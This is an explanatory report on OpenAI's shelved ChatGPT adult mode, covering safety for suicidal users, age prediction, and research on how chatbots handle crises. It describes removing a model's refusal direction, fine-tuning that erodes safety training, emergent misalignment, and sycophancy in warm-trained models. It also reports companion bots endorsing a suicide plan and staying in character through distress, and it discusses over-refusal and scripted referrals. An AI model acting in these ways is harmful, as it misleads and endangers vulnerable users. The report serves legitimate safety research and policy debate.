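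The researchers then removed the refusal direction by replacing each activation *h* with *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*, where *d* is that direction scaled to length 1. This deletes only the part of *h* that lies along *d*. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%. But the share of its replies with at least one fault, such as ignoring the distress or giving wrong information, rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. Across both models and three collections of posts, faulty replies became more common in five of the six comparisons.

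Deleting a direction from a small model is much cruder than training a large one to write erotica, so these percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT. But they show that a model can stop refusing suicidal people and give them worse responses.

Rewarding a model for one kind of content can also change how it handles other kinds. Suppose OpenAI rewards a model for writing love scenes it used to refuse. The model could learn to write love scenes for adults, or to follow a story wherever it seems to be going. It would earn the same reward either way as long as every training story is about love, so the difference would appear only when someone like Martin steers a story towards death.

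Some conversations also fall under both the rules on fiction, which favour staying in character, and the rules for users at risk, which may require the chatbot to break character. The Model Spec gives priority to the user's safety, but this helps only if the model detects that the user may be in danger.

### A love story that may be a warning

Imagine that Martin has an adult account on a chatbot that permits erotic role-play. The chatbot plays Elena, a lighthouse keeper, and Martin plays the sailor who loves her. After an hour of tender and sometimes explicit scenes, he writes four lines:

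| What Martin writes | Why it could be fiction | Why it could be about him |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to be with you for good, where nobody can part us." | Lovers in romances often talk like this | Elena exists only in the chat, so he cannot join her in life |
| "Everything is in order now. I can leave tonight." | The sailor is about to go to sea | People planning suicide sometimes settle their affairs |
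| "My sister is having the dog." | It is a small detail of the sailor's life | The sailor has no sister or dog, but Martin has a sister |
| "Don't break the spell. Just tell me you're waiting." | Users often ask a chatbot to stay in character | He may want to avoid a question about himself |

A classifier that checked each message separately could easily label all four as fiction. They come from an adult who asked for a romance, and they follow an hour of harmless story. The line about the dog is the best clue because it doesn't fit the story, but only a system that processes the earlier story too could detect that.

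The chatbot should drop the character and ask Martin, in its own voice, whether he is thinking about suicide. If he says yes or avoids the question, it should keep Elena out of the conversation and help him reach a crisis line or his sister. If he plausibly explains that he is writing a tragedy, the story can continue, though Elena should not invite the sailor to his death. The question would take a novelist about a minute to answer, but if the chatbot stays in character and Elena says she is waiting, Martin could take it as encouragement to die.

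*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a small test of ten therapy and companion bots. All of them responded to explicit talk of suicide, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". One of the three called eternity "a place where we could be together, free from pain and suffering".

Longer role-play gives a chatbot more chances to respond unsafely. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions to simulated users who pressed them towards 13 kinds of harm, from self-harm to manipulation. The share of conversations in which the model gave in rose from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven. In 84% of the seven-turn failures, the model's first reply had been safe.

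The same researchers tested how well other models could detect these failures. On self-harm, the best general-purpose model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 43.8 out of 100, and the best ready-made safety classifier scored 26.9. The scoring is strict, because a system gets no credit for self-harm if it flags a dangerous reply but puts it in the wrong category. A classifier trained on companion conversations averaged 68.3 across all categories, against 57.2 for the best general-purpose model. But it classifies the chatbot's replies, so it might flag Elena's invitation and still miss Martin's hints.

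Detection also produces false alarms in real conversations. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had shared on Reddit. The stronger models were accurate overall but still flagged some harmless conversations.

The timing of risky content is also a problem. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 users of role-play companions for two weeks, including one week of daily use. Among participants with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety, risky content appeared at less predictable times and varied more in duration. A safeguard that checks only the start of a role-play could easily miss this content.

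### Warmer models make more mistakes

Altman promised a friendlier ChatGPT as well as erotica, and the most thorough experiment on side effects concerns friendliness. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) appeared in *Nature* in April. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. The instructions, given in a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), asked for "sincere reassurance" and the style of a trusted friend.

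The researchers then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to imitate the warm replies. The original and warm versions answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

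The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Most models will say that coughing does not prevent a heart attack. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a model trained to be warmer calls coughing "an interesting response". The gap in accuracy between the warmer and original models was largest when users were both distressed and mistaken, as someone with a delusion may be. However, the researchers tested factual questions rather than delusions.

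Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style to check whether any retraining would have the same effect. These models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Asking a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

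Training the models to be warmer made them more agreeable about facts, but they still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. If ChatGPT behaved the same way, a friendlier version would still refuse to give Martin instructions for self-harm, but it might agree more readily that nobody would miss him.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, doubt that warmth is the main cause. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama-3.1-8B lost nine points on a truthfulness test either way. The researchers mainly blame the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

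Both results could be right, because Ibrahim and colleagues used the cold style only on their three largest models, while Shi and colleagues studied only small models, which may lose accuracy after almost any retraining. A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some reason to worry about warm training. When the training material resembled the tests, warm training lowered honesty scores by 9 to 23 points in all three models. Models trained to match their tone to the subject scored higher on honesty every time, although the honesty test had only 125 questions.

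### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on harmful material can affect a model's behavior well beyond the subject of that material. In 2025, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. What a model learns seems to depend partly on the intention the examples imply.

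One explanation is that harmful examples teach the model to play a certain kind of character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training drew on the same small set of internal features, which existed before the training. Blocking those features during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) similarly found that three of the five most important locations in the network were the same in every misaligned model.

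Other results suggest caution. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), small details of the training data can change the effect. In that study, a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in reply length largely explained the apparent improvement. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the damage varied from question to question. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* described the cause as still contested.

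These findings give no reason to expect that training a model on lawful love stories between adults would make it malicious. They do suggest that the choice of stories matters, because a collection that included stories presenting abuse as enjoyable would be closer to the harmful examples in these experiments.

A model can also lose some of its safety training without becoming malicious, even when the new examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the weights, so later training can easily disturb it. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless training left three audio models complying with 24% to 66% of the harmful requests in a standard test, under the conditions that affected each model most. A written instruction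 to refuse such requests cut compliance to below 1%, though up to 6% of requests still succeeded on another test. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) had already shown that 100 harmful examples could undo protections in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Role-play is the closest of these cases to adult mode. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of a small Llama model, each to play a different character. On average, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, and the copies playing villains did worse than the others. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) found that training on role-play examples usually weakened safety but sometimes strengthened it in Mistral and Qwen2 models. Examples in which the model identified itself as an AI helped preserve safety.

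The training examples may explain the difference from the warmth experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included conversations in which the chatbot refused a request, so their models kept learning to refuse as they learned to be warm. A developer training a model for erotica could similarly include conversations in which a romance turns into a crisis.

### Companion products and adult mode

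No published test seems to compare how a model handles self-harm before and after training for erotic or companion use. The nearest study, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), compares finished products. It simulated six people in suicidal crisis, who held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. Another model flagged harmful behaviour, such as validating hopeless beliefs or drawing the user away from other people.

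| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful flags | Conversations in which it recognised the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika | 76.7–92.5% | 44.2–58.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 88.3% |

Grok usually detected the danger but still responded harmfully. When the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the share of Grok's conversations with at least five flags rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%.

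Grok differs from the other products in its model, instructions, design and safety training as well as its permissive content rules, and the researchers say their data cannot separate these possible causes. Some companion companies may also have put less effort into safety. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found that only seven of 15 companion chatbots had self-harm policies, compared with all ten general assistants. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found that Replika often mirrored or normalised self-harm, but they also tested a finished product, so their results cannot separate the causes either. The comparison by Liao, Lim and colleagues does not cover delusions.

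OpenAI may have run into a different kind of spillover before it shelved adult mode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI's engineers struggled to train models to write explicit material reliably after earlier training had taught the models to avoid it. When the engineers used data with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out.

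The article draws on a Financial Times report, but its paragraph on the training problems cites no source and gives no figures. The account is plausible, since the role-playing game that Adler's team investigated in 2021 had also drifted into scenes involving children and violence. Even if it is accurate, it shows one kind of sexual content leading to another and doesn't cover how the models treated suicidal users. One OpenAI adviser did warn that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach".

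### Keeping safeguards steady

Developers can reduce these side effects by training against them. Zhao and colleagues identified the role-play examples most likely to weaken safety and penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour on them. In a test with ten characters, the original Llama model refused 98.5% of harmful requests. It refused 76.4% after ordinary role-play training and 92.5% after the safer method, which caused no loss of role-playing skill.

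Martin needs more than the refusal of harmful requests, and Goel and colleagues provide better evidence on his other needs. Telling models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts often made them engage more readily but not more safely. The researchers also gave models a protocol, developed with clinicians, for acknowledging distress, checking on safety and suggesting support. It reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. When models had both this information about the message and the protocol, 1.9% to 3.3% of their replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, compared with 17.8% to 63.9% when they had neither.

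The researchers then partly restored Phi-4-mini's tendency to refuse while leaving the protocol in place. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but faulty replies rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%. How often a model refuses and how well it answers can therefore change separately. Another model graded the replies. The tests used single messages, so the protocol might work less well an hour into a romantic story.

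Retraining the chatbot does not change the weights of a separate classifier, so the classifier offers another kind of protection. It can still miss a larger share of people at risk if the conversations change. Suppose it catches 90% of them in ordinary conversation but only 60% in role-play. If role-play accounts for 5% of conversations with people at risk, it catches 88.5% of them overall. If looser rules raise that share to 30%, it catches 81%, even though neither the classifier nor the chatbot's response to a crisis has become worse. To prevent this, the developer would have to improve detection in role-play before permitting more of it.

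## Whether looser rules can be limited to adults who are not at risk

A developer that suspects looser rules are riskier for some people can try to offer those rules only to others. Altman's plan depended on OpenAI first separating adults from minors, then treating adults in a mental-health crisis differently from other adults. Age is easier to establish than a mental-health crisis, yet reported errors in OpenAI's age checks contributed to the plan's failure.

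### Estimating a user's age

Teenagers can type any birthday when they sign up, so a company that relies on stated ages will mistake some of them for adults. OpenAI began adding age-prediction software to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the signals the software uses include how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the owner gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the person talks about.

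None of these signals is strong evidence of age by itself. Someone who asks about algebra homework at four in the afternoon could be a pupil, a parent or a teacher. When OpenAI is not confident about a person's age, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers. The estimate can also change, so a 30-year-old who has used the adult version for years may be moved to the teenage one.

An adult whose age OpenAI has predicted wrongly can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that verifies ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only the result and age information such as a date of birth. OpenAI then stops predicting his age. Biometric Update complained that OpenAI promotes this process as "fast" and "simple" without plainly labelling it as biometrics. An adult who dislikes having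 software guess his age from his habits can stop it only by completing Persona's check, and OpenAI does not offer that option on every account.

Age prediction involves the same kind of trade-off as detecting distress. The table below is based on 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, 100 million of them under 18. The error rates are invented, except for the 12% in the middle row, which the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026.

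| How readily the software assumes a user is under 18 | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 20 million (20%) | 16 million (2%) |
| Moderately | 12 million (12%) | 40 million (5%) |
| Readily | 4 million (4%) | 120 million (15%) |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom one protects another 8 million minors and wrongly restricts another 80 million adults, or ten adults for each minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the age estimate controls. At present, if the software mistakes a minor for an adult, ChatGPT's stricter limits on romantic role-play and graphic violence don't apply. With adult mode, the same minor could also have got erotica. A company that loosens its rules for adults therefore has reason to make its age test stricter, and more adults would then have to prove their age.

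### What the 12% figure means

According to the Journal's report, as The Decoder summarises it, OpenAI's software had at times taken minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the calculation would be simple:

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

Twelve million minors a week would have been able to open adult mode, even though more than 98% of the accounts that ChatGPT treated as adult would have belonged to adults.

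The true number could be lower than 12 million, because teenagers who give their real age when they sign up get the protections whatever the software predicts. If 40 million of the 100 million did so, and the 12% rate applied only to the other 60 million, 7.2 million would go without them. If OpenAI instead measured the 12% across all minors, including those who gave their real age, the total would still be 12 million, and the software would be missing one in five of those who lied. It is unclear from the published reports which group OpenAI tested.

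The rate may also be out of date, since Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes it as the rate "at one point". OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. A single average also hides differences between ages, since a 17-year-old's habits probably resemble an adult's more than a 13-year-old's do. Many of the minors who got through would never have asked for erotica.

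The Next Web gives a different figure, an error rate of about 10%, and takes it to mean that one in ten users could be misclassified. If the software misjudged 10% of adults as well as 10% of minors, it would put 80 million adults in the teenage version, eight times the number of minors it let into the adult version.

The number matters much less if everyone who wants erotica has to show proof of age. The Independent quotes Altman as promising erotica for "verified adults", and code in the ChatGPT app referred to age verification for the feature. But The Next Web reported that OpenAI was relying on age prediction instead of firm identity checks. Those checks would have kept out far more minors, though some could still have borrowed an adult's account or ID. Adults would also have had to identify themselves to a company to read erotica, which many would prefer to do anonymously.

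### Adult mode from promise to shelving

Altman announced the plan in a post on 14 October 2025, with release set for that December. The Decoder reports that he had not warned his staff, and that the post frustrated people inside the company because OpenAI had introduced its well-being council only hours earlier. OpenAI missed the December date and moved the release to the first quarter of 2026.

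In January, OpenAI briefed the council's eight members on its progress with the feature. All eight opposed it, fearing that users would become dependent and that minors would gain access. One mentioned users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council, which had no veto, that it intended to go ahead.

TechRadar, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy, soon after she raised concerns about adult mode. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false".

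The planned product was narrower than much of the publicity suggested, covering only text, with no erotic images, voice or video. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reports that OpenAI was also training its models to discourage exclusive emotional dependence and to encourage users to keep up their real relationships. So the company accepted that adults, too, could become too attached, but the chatbot that discouraged this attachment would also have taken part in the conversations that might produce it.

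In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Futurism quotes the company as saying it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

The paper's account, as other outlets summarise it, gives several reasons. Some employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors saw a risk to the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside". Engineers had trouble training the models to write explicit material without producing illegal scenarios, and the age checks were unreliable. OpenAI was also dropping side projects, including its Sora video app, to focus on its main business. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors,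 investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that people inside the company had discussed scrapping adult mode altogether.

OpenAI wanted to study the long-term effects of erotic conversations and attachment to a chatbot before making a decision, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). That research could take years. In the four-week British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, warmth increased attachment, but the trial was too short to show how that attachment affects people over a year. Because ChatGPT's rules prohibit erotic conversations, OpenAI would also need either volunteers for an experiment or people who already use another company's erotic chatbot.

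Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026) reported that the adult-content option still had no launch date and that the restrictions on erotica still applied. OpenAI does not appear to have released the option by early December.

### The teenage version and what adults go without

While adult mode remained on hold, OpenAI used age prediction to tighten the rules for minors. It launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the software estimates to be under 18, gets this version automatically.

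OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes homework tools, break reminders and stronger protections on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. Besides banning romantic role-play, the rules bar ChatGPT from using romantic language with a teenager, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. Common Sense Media tested the protections that autumn and found that some worked poorly, so not every teenager gets the protection OpenAI intends.

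Elgan treats these rules as evidence against the adult version. He points out that the adult version already deflects conversations about suicide and that the teenage version is only slightly stricter on that subject. He thinks the important difference is in the features that cause attachment, which he says OpenAI leaves on for adults because attached customers pay for subscriptions, see more advertising and are less likely to switch to a rival. He argues that removing those features would not make ChatGPT any less useful as a source of information.

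One reply is Altman's principle of treating adults like adults. An adult who enjoys ChatGPT as a flirtatious character or a talkative companion would lose something if OpenAI removed it. OpenAI also says its rules for teenagers reflect differences in impulse control and susceptibility to peer influence, so it can apply them to teenagers and not to adults without being inconsistent.

That reply is strongest as an argument against imposing the teenage rules on all adults. It does not justify denying those rules to adults who want them. ChatGPT has a setting for adults, "Reduce sensitive content", that makes it more cautious about graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. But according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, turning it on does not restore all the protections of the teenage version. If adults are entitled to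 choose a chatbot that acts like a friend, they should also be entitled to choose one that never implies it has feelings.

According to the same page, ChatGPT gives about a week's notice before it removes the teenage protections when a user turns 18. The protections then switch off by default, and any link to a parent's account ends. A 17-year-old whose mother would have received an alert about self-harm can therefore lose that safeguard within days, even if her state of mind has not changed. She can invite her mother to link the accounts again or name a trusted contact, but she has to do so herself.

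### Companions at xAI and Character.AI

Grok's developer, xAI, permits much of what OpenAI decided to hold back. In July 2025 it introduced Ani, an animated companion. Euronews (2025) describes an "affection system" in which the user's choices in conversation affect whether she blushes or sends a heart. According to LBC, building up the relationship unlocks more explicit material. This design ties the loosened content to attachment, since a user who wants to see more has to keep building the relationship. Even a perfect age check would leave that incentive in place for adults.

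According to a statement that Euronews attributes to Grok, the explicit version required a deliberate command from the user and proof of age. But Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment from January 2026, found that the website did not check ages and that the mobile app only asked users their age. Grok did not use other signals to identify teenagers either, so they could easily reach companions made for erotic role-play. xAI's terms require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18, but Common Sense Media says the company does not enforce this.

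A stricter identity check could be expensive for xAI because it would turn away some adults as well as minors. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) covers a report that explicit uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok's ability to create sexualised images, according to *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026). Those cases concern images, so they will not settle whether Ani harms lonely or suicidal users.

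Character.AI instead tightened its rules, ending open-ended role-play for under-18s after the lawsuit over the 14-year-old in Florida. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that one of the company's characters formed a sexually abusive relationship with him. This limit is broader than a ban on sexual content because it also rules out a nonsexual friendship with a character that continues every night. It would make sense to critics who worry more about attachment than subject matter. But it protects only the minors Character.AI can identify, and it leaves the product unchanged for adults.

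### Adults whom an age check would admit

Martin would pass any age check, and so would most of the people whose cases began this dispute. Sophie Rottenberg was 29, Stein-Erik Soelberg was 56, and six of the seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 concerned adults. Keeping minors out would therefore leave much of the alleged harm untouched. The number of adult cases doesn't show that adults are in more danger than teenagers, since most of ChatGPT's users are adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mark Cuban raised the risk to adults in October 2025, when he wrote that he was "not sure that it can't psychologically damage young adults".

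Altman said that only a very small percentage of users were in a fragile state. The New York Times investigation excerpted by Slashdot found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases are few among hundreds of millions of users, though reporters can find only some of them. Specialists told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who could make up 5% to 15% of the population.

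If 5% to 15% of adults are prone to delusional thinking, that would be between 40 million and 120 million people among 800 million adults. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures measure different things, since most people who are prone to delusional thinking never become psychotic. But a company that wants to act before an adult falls ill has to consider the larger group, which is too big to describe as a tiny minority.

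### Letting people exclude themselves

One way to avoid having to judge which adults are at risk is to let them decide for themselves. In gambling, people who fear losing control can ask a casino or betting site to bar them for a fixed period, and they usually can't reverse the decision early. Some countries have a shared register that covers many operators. The scheme works by holding people to a decision they made when they were calm.

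ChatGPT's nearest equivalent is much weaker. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that an adult can turn the setting on or off under "Safety". Martin could turn it on after a bad weekend and turn it off at two o'clock on Wednesday morning, when he most needs it. In some cases a change applies only to new conversations, so if he turned the setting on partway through a romance with Elena, she might be just as affectionate when he returned to the old chat.

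A developer could make the setting harder to reverse, for instance by waiting a week before removing the protection. This would require no diagnosis, no ID and no new information about Martin except that he had asked for it. It would also respect his freedom more than a ban would, because he would set the limit himself.

Making the exclusion harder to evade would require users to give up more privacy. Martin could open a second ChatGPT account under another email address, and OpenAI could stop him only by checking who he was. He could also switch to Grok. A shared register might prevent that, but it would give several companies a list of people who considered themselves vulnerable to chatbots. A leak of that list would be far more damaging than a leak of their ages.

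Self-exclusion also depends on people recognising the danger. Someone worried about erotic role-play taking up every evening might use it, but a man in the early stages of mania, who feels better than he has in years, probably wouldn't. It could still help him if he had been ill before and set it up while well, which is also how Trusted Contact works.

### Screening for vulnerability

Alternatively, the company could decide who is at risk before it grants access, either by asking adults to complete a questionnaire about their mental health or by inferring their risk from past conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 adults are prone to delusional thinking, and that a questionnaire identifies 80 of them but also flags 10% of the other 900. The company would exclude 170 people, 90 of them wrongly, and admit 20 who are prone to delusional thinking. At the same rates, among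 800 million adults, it would wrongly exclude 72 million and admit 16 million who are vulnerable. People could also lie on the questionnaire.

Inferring who is at risk from their conversations is harder to fool but more intrusive. Persona can check a date of birth once and delete the documents, but vulnerability changes, so OpenAI would have to keep examining what people wrote and keep a record of the result. Its safety summaries already do this in a limited way, but they are temporary and apply only to serious safety concerns. A lasting label that excluded someone from a product would be closer to a medical record, except that software would write it without a doctor examining the person.

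Exclusion might also make distress harder to detect. If Martin knew that mentioning his loneliness could end his nightly conversations with Elena, he would have a reason to keep quiet about it. If he did, ChatGPT would not see his remark about having no reason to stick around, which is the best evidence that he is in danger.

OpenAI can avoid part of this problem by responding to the conversation instead of classifying the person in advance. Martin keeps his access, and the chatbot interrupts the romance only when he seems to be at risk. But he then depends on the chatbot to detect indirect remarks, where chatbots did worst in the Oxford study. The approach also does nothing about an attachment that grows for months without any alarming messages.

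## What strict rules and false alarms cost users

Altman argued for looser rules by pointing to the drawbacks of caution for most users, but caution may hurt people in distress more. A chatbot that cuts off a conversation about suicide, or makes someone afraid to start one, could take away help that the person was getting.

### What people with suicidal thoughts get from chatbots

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 American adults who had a recent mental-health concern and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Of the respondents, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in that time, and 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

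When asked why they had turned to a chatbot instead of a person, 62.4% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone. About half as many said they couldn't afford professional help (30.7%) or couldn't get it soon enough (29.2%). About one in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who looked after a husband with Alzheimer's, worried that nobody would watch him during a hospital stay.

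About three-quarters of participants said their conversations with AI were often or very often helpful, while 3% said they were often or very often harmful. People with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as everyone else. Of the 107 participants who put great importance on staying safe from urges to harm themselves, 61% said AI helped with this often or almost every time.

People with active suicidal thoughts also reported more harm. Of this group, 67% said a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of other participants. So the people who might lose most from stricter rules also have the greatest need for protection from harmful replies.

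The survey missed anyone who had stopped using chatbots more than a year earlier, and people who felt helped did not necessarily get better. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 53 people who had used AI in a mental-health crisis what they did next. Sixty per cent took a constructive step: 22% tried a coping exercise, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. Some of them might have done so without the AI, and only four had been actively suicidal at the time.

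### Scripted replies

Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked six possible replies to someone who says "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it". Their favourite acknowledged what the person had said and then gave standard crisis resources, so they did not object to helplines in themselves. They were divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

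The researchers also scored how strongly each person preferred replies that offered resources or a handover over replies that continued the conversation. The average was +1.30 among people with no recent suicidal thoughts, +0.54 among people with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. The people most likely to need a handover therefore had almost no preference, on average, between the two kinds of reply.

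They were much more negative about generic or repetitive replies, which 81% had received. Almost two-thirds of those people said a chatbot should not respond that way. People who encountered such replies more often also reported more bad outcomes, with a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for sycophancy. The category includes forgetting what a user said last time, so it covers more than helpline messages.

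Little evidence suggests that chatbot referrals lead to calls. In the same survey, people whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support had about the same odds of contacting a professional as other people (an odds ratio of 1.09, where 1 means no difference). The plausible range, from 0.66 to 1.86, is too wide to rule out a real benefit. People whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (an odds ratio of 2.00). None of the 53 people in the study by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline, although some chatbots had repeatedly recommended one.

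*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten mental-health professionals and six people who used chatbots for mental-health support. One user avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared the police might turn up. Another felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, which he already knew he could do. A third was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so he could follow the advice more easily than many people.

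### Ending the conversation or staying in it

Clinicians disagree about what a chatbot should do when someone mentions suicide. Some of those Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted it to hand the person over to human care immediately. One cited the principle of doing no harm, because nobody can predict how someone in crisis will interpret a chatbot's reply. Another pointed out that a professional can observe the person's mood. Chatbots sometimes encouraged self-harm in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, which gives some support to the case for a handover.

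Others worried about how a handover feels. One clinician said a person who gets only a phone number may think "the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought someone who already felt hopeless would take a refusal as proof that even the AI didn't want to help. A chatbot that has ended the conversation cannot try to repair the relationship afterwards, as a therapist can after breaking a client's trust by reporting a suicide risk.

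In a survey for the same study, professionals rated refusals 4.07 on average, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), while users rated them 3.64. Both averages are close to neutral. The researchers took the scenarios mostly from online complaints, which probably lowered the ratings.

OpenAI decided in its 2024 rules that its chatbot should keep talking with the user, and other developers now take much the same approach. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended help at first, but their responses varied greatly after the user refused. The table shows how five of them replied to refusals.

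| Chatbot | Replies urging outside help | Replies asking about safety | Replies offering to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7% | 11.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its referral but almost never asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the user refused once, but it kept asking about safety and raised outside help again in 76% of conversations after the subject changed. GPT-5.6 Luna usually did everything in the table, so a developer can build a chatbot that both keeps someone company and points them towards other people.

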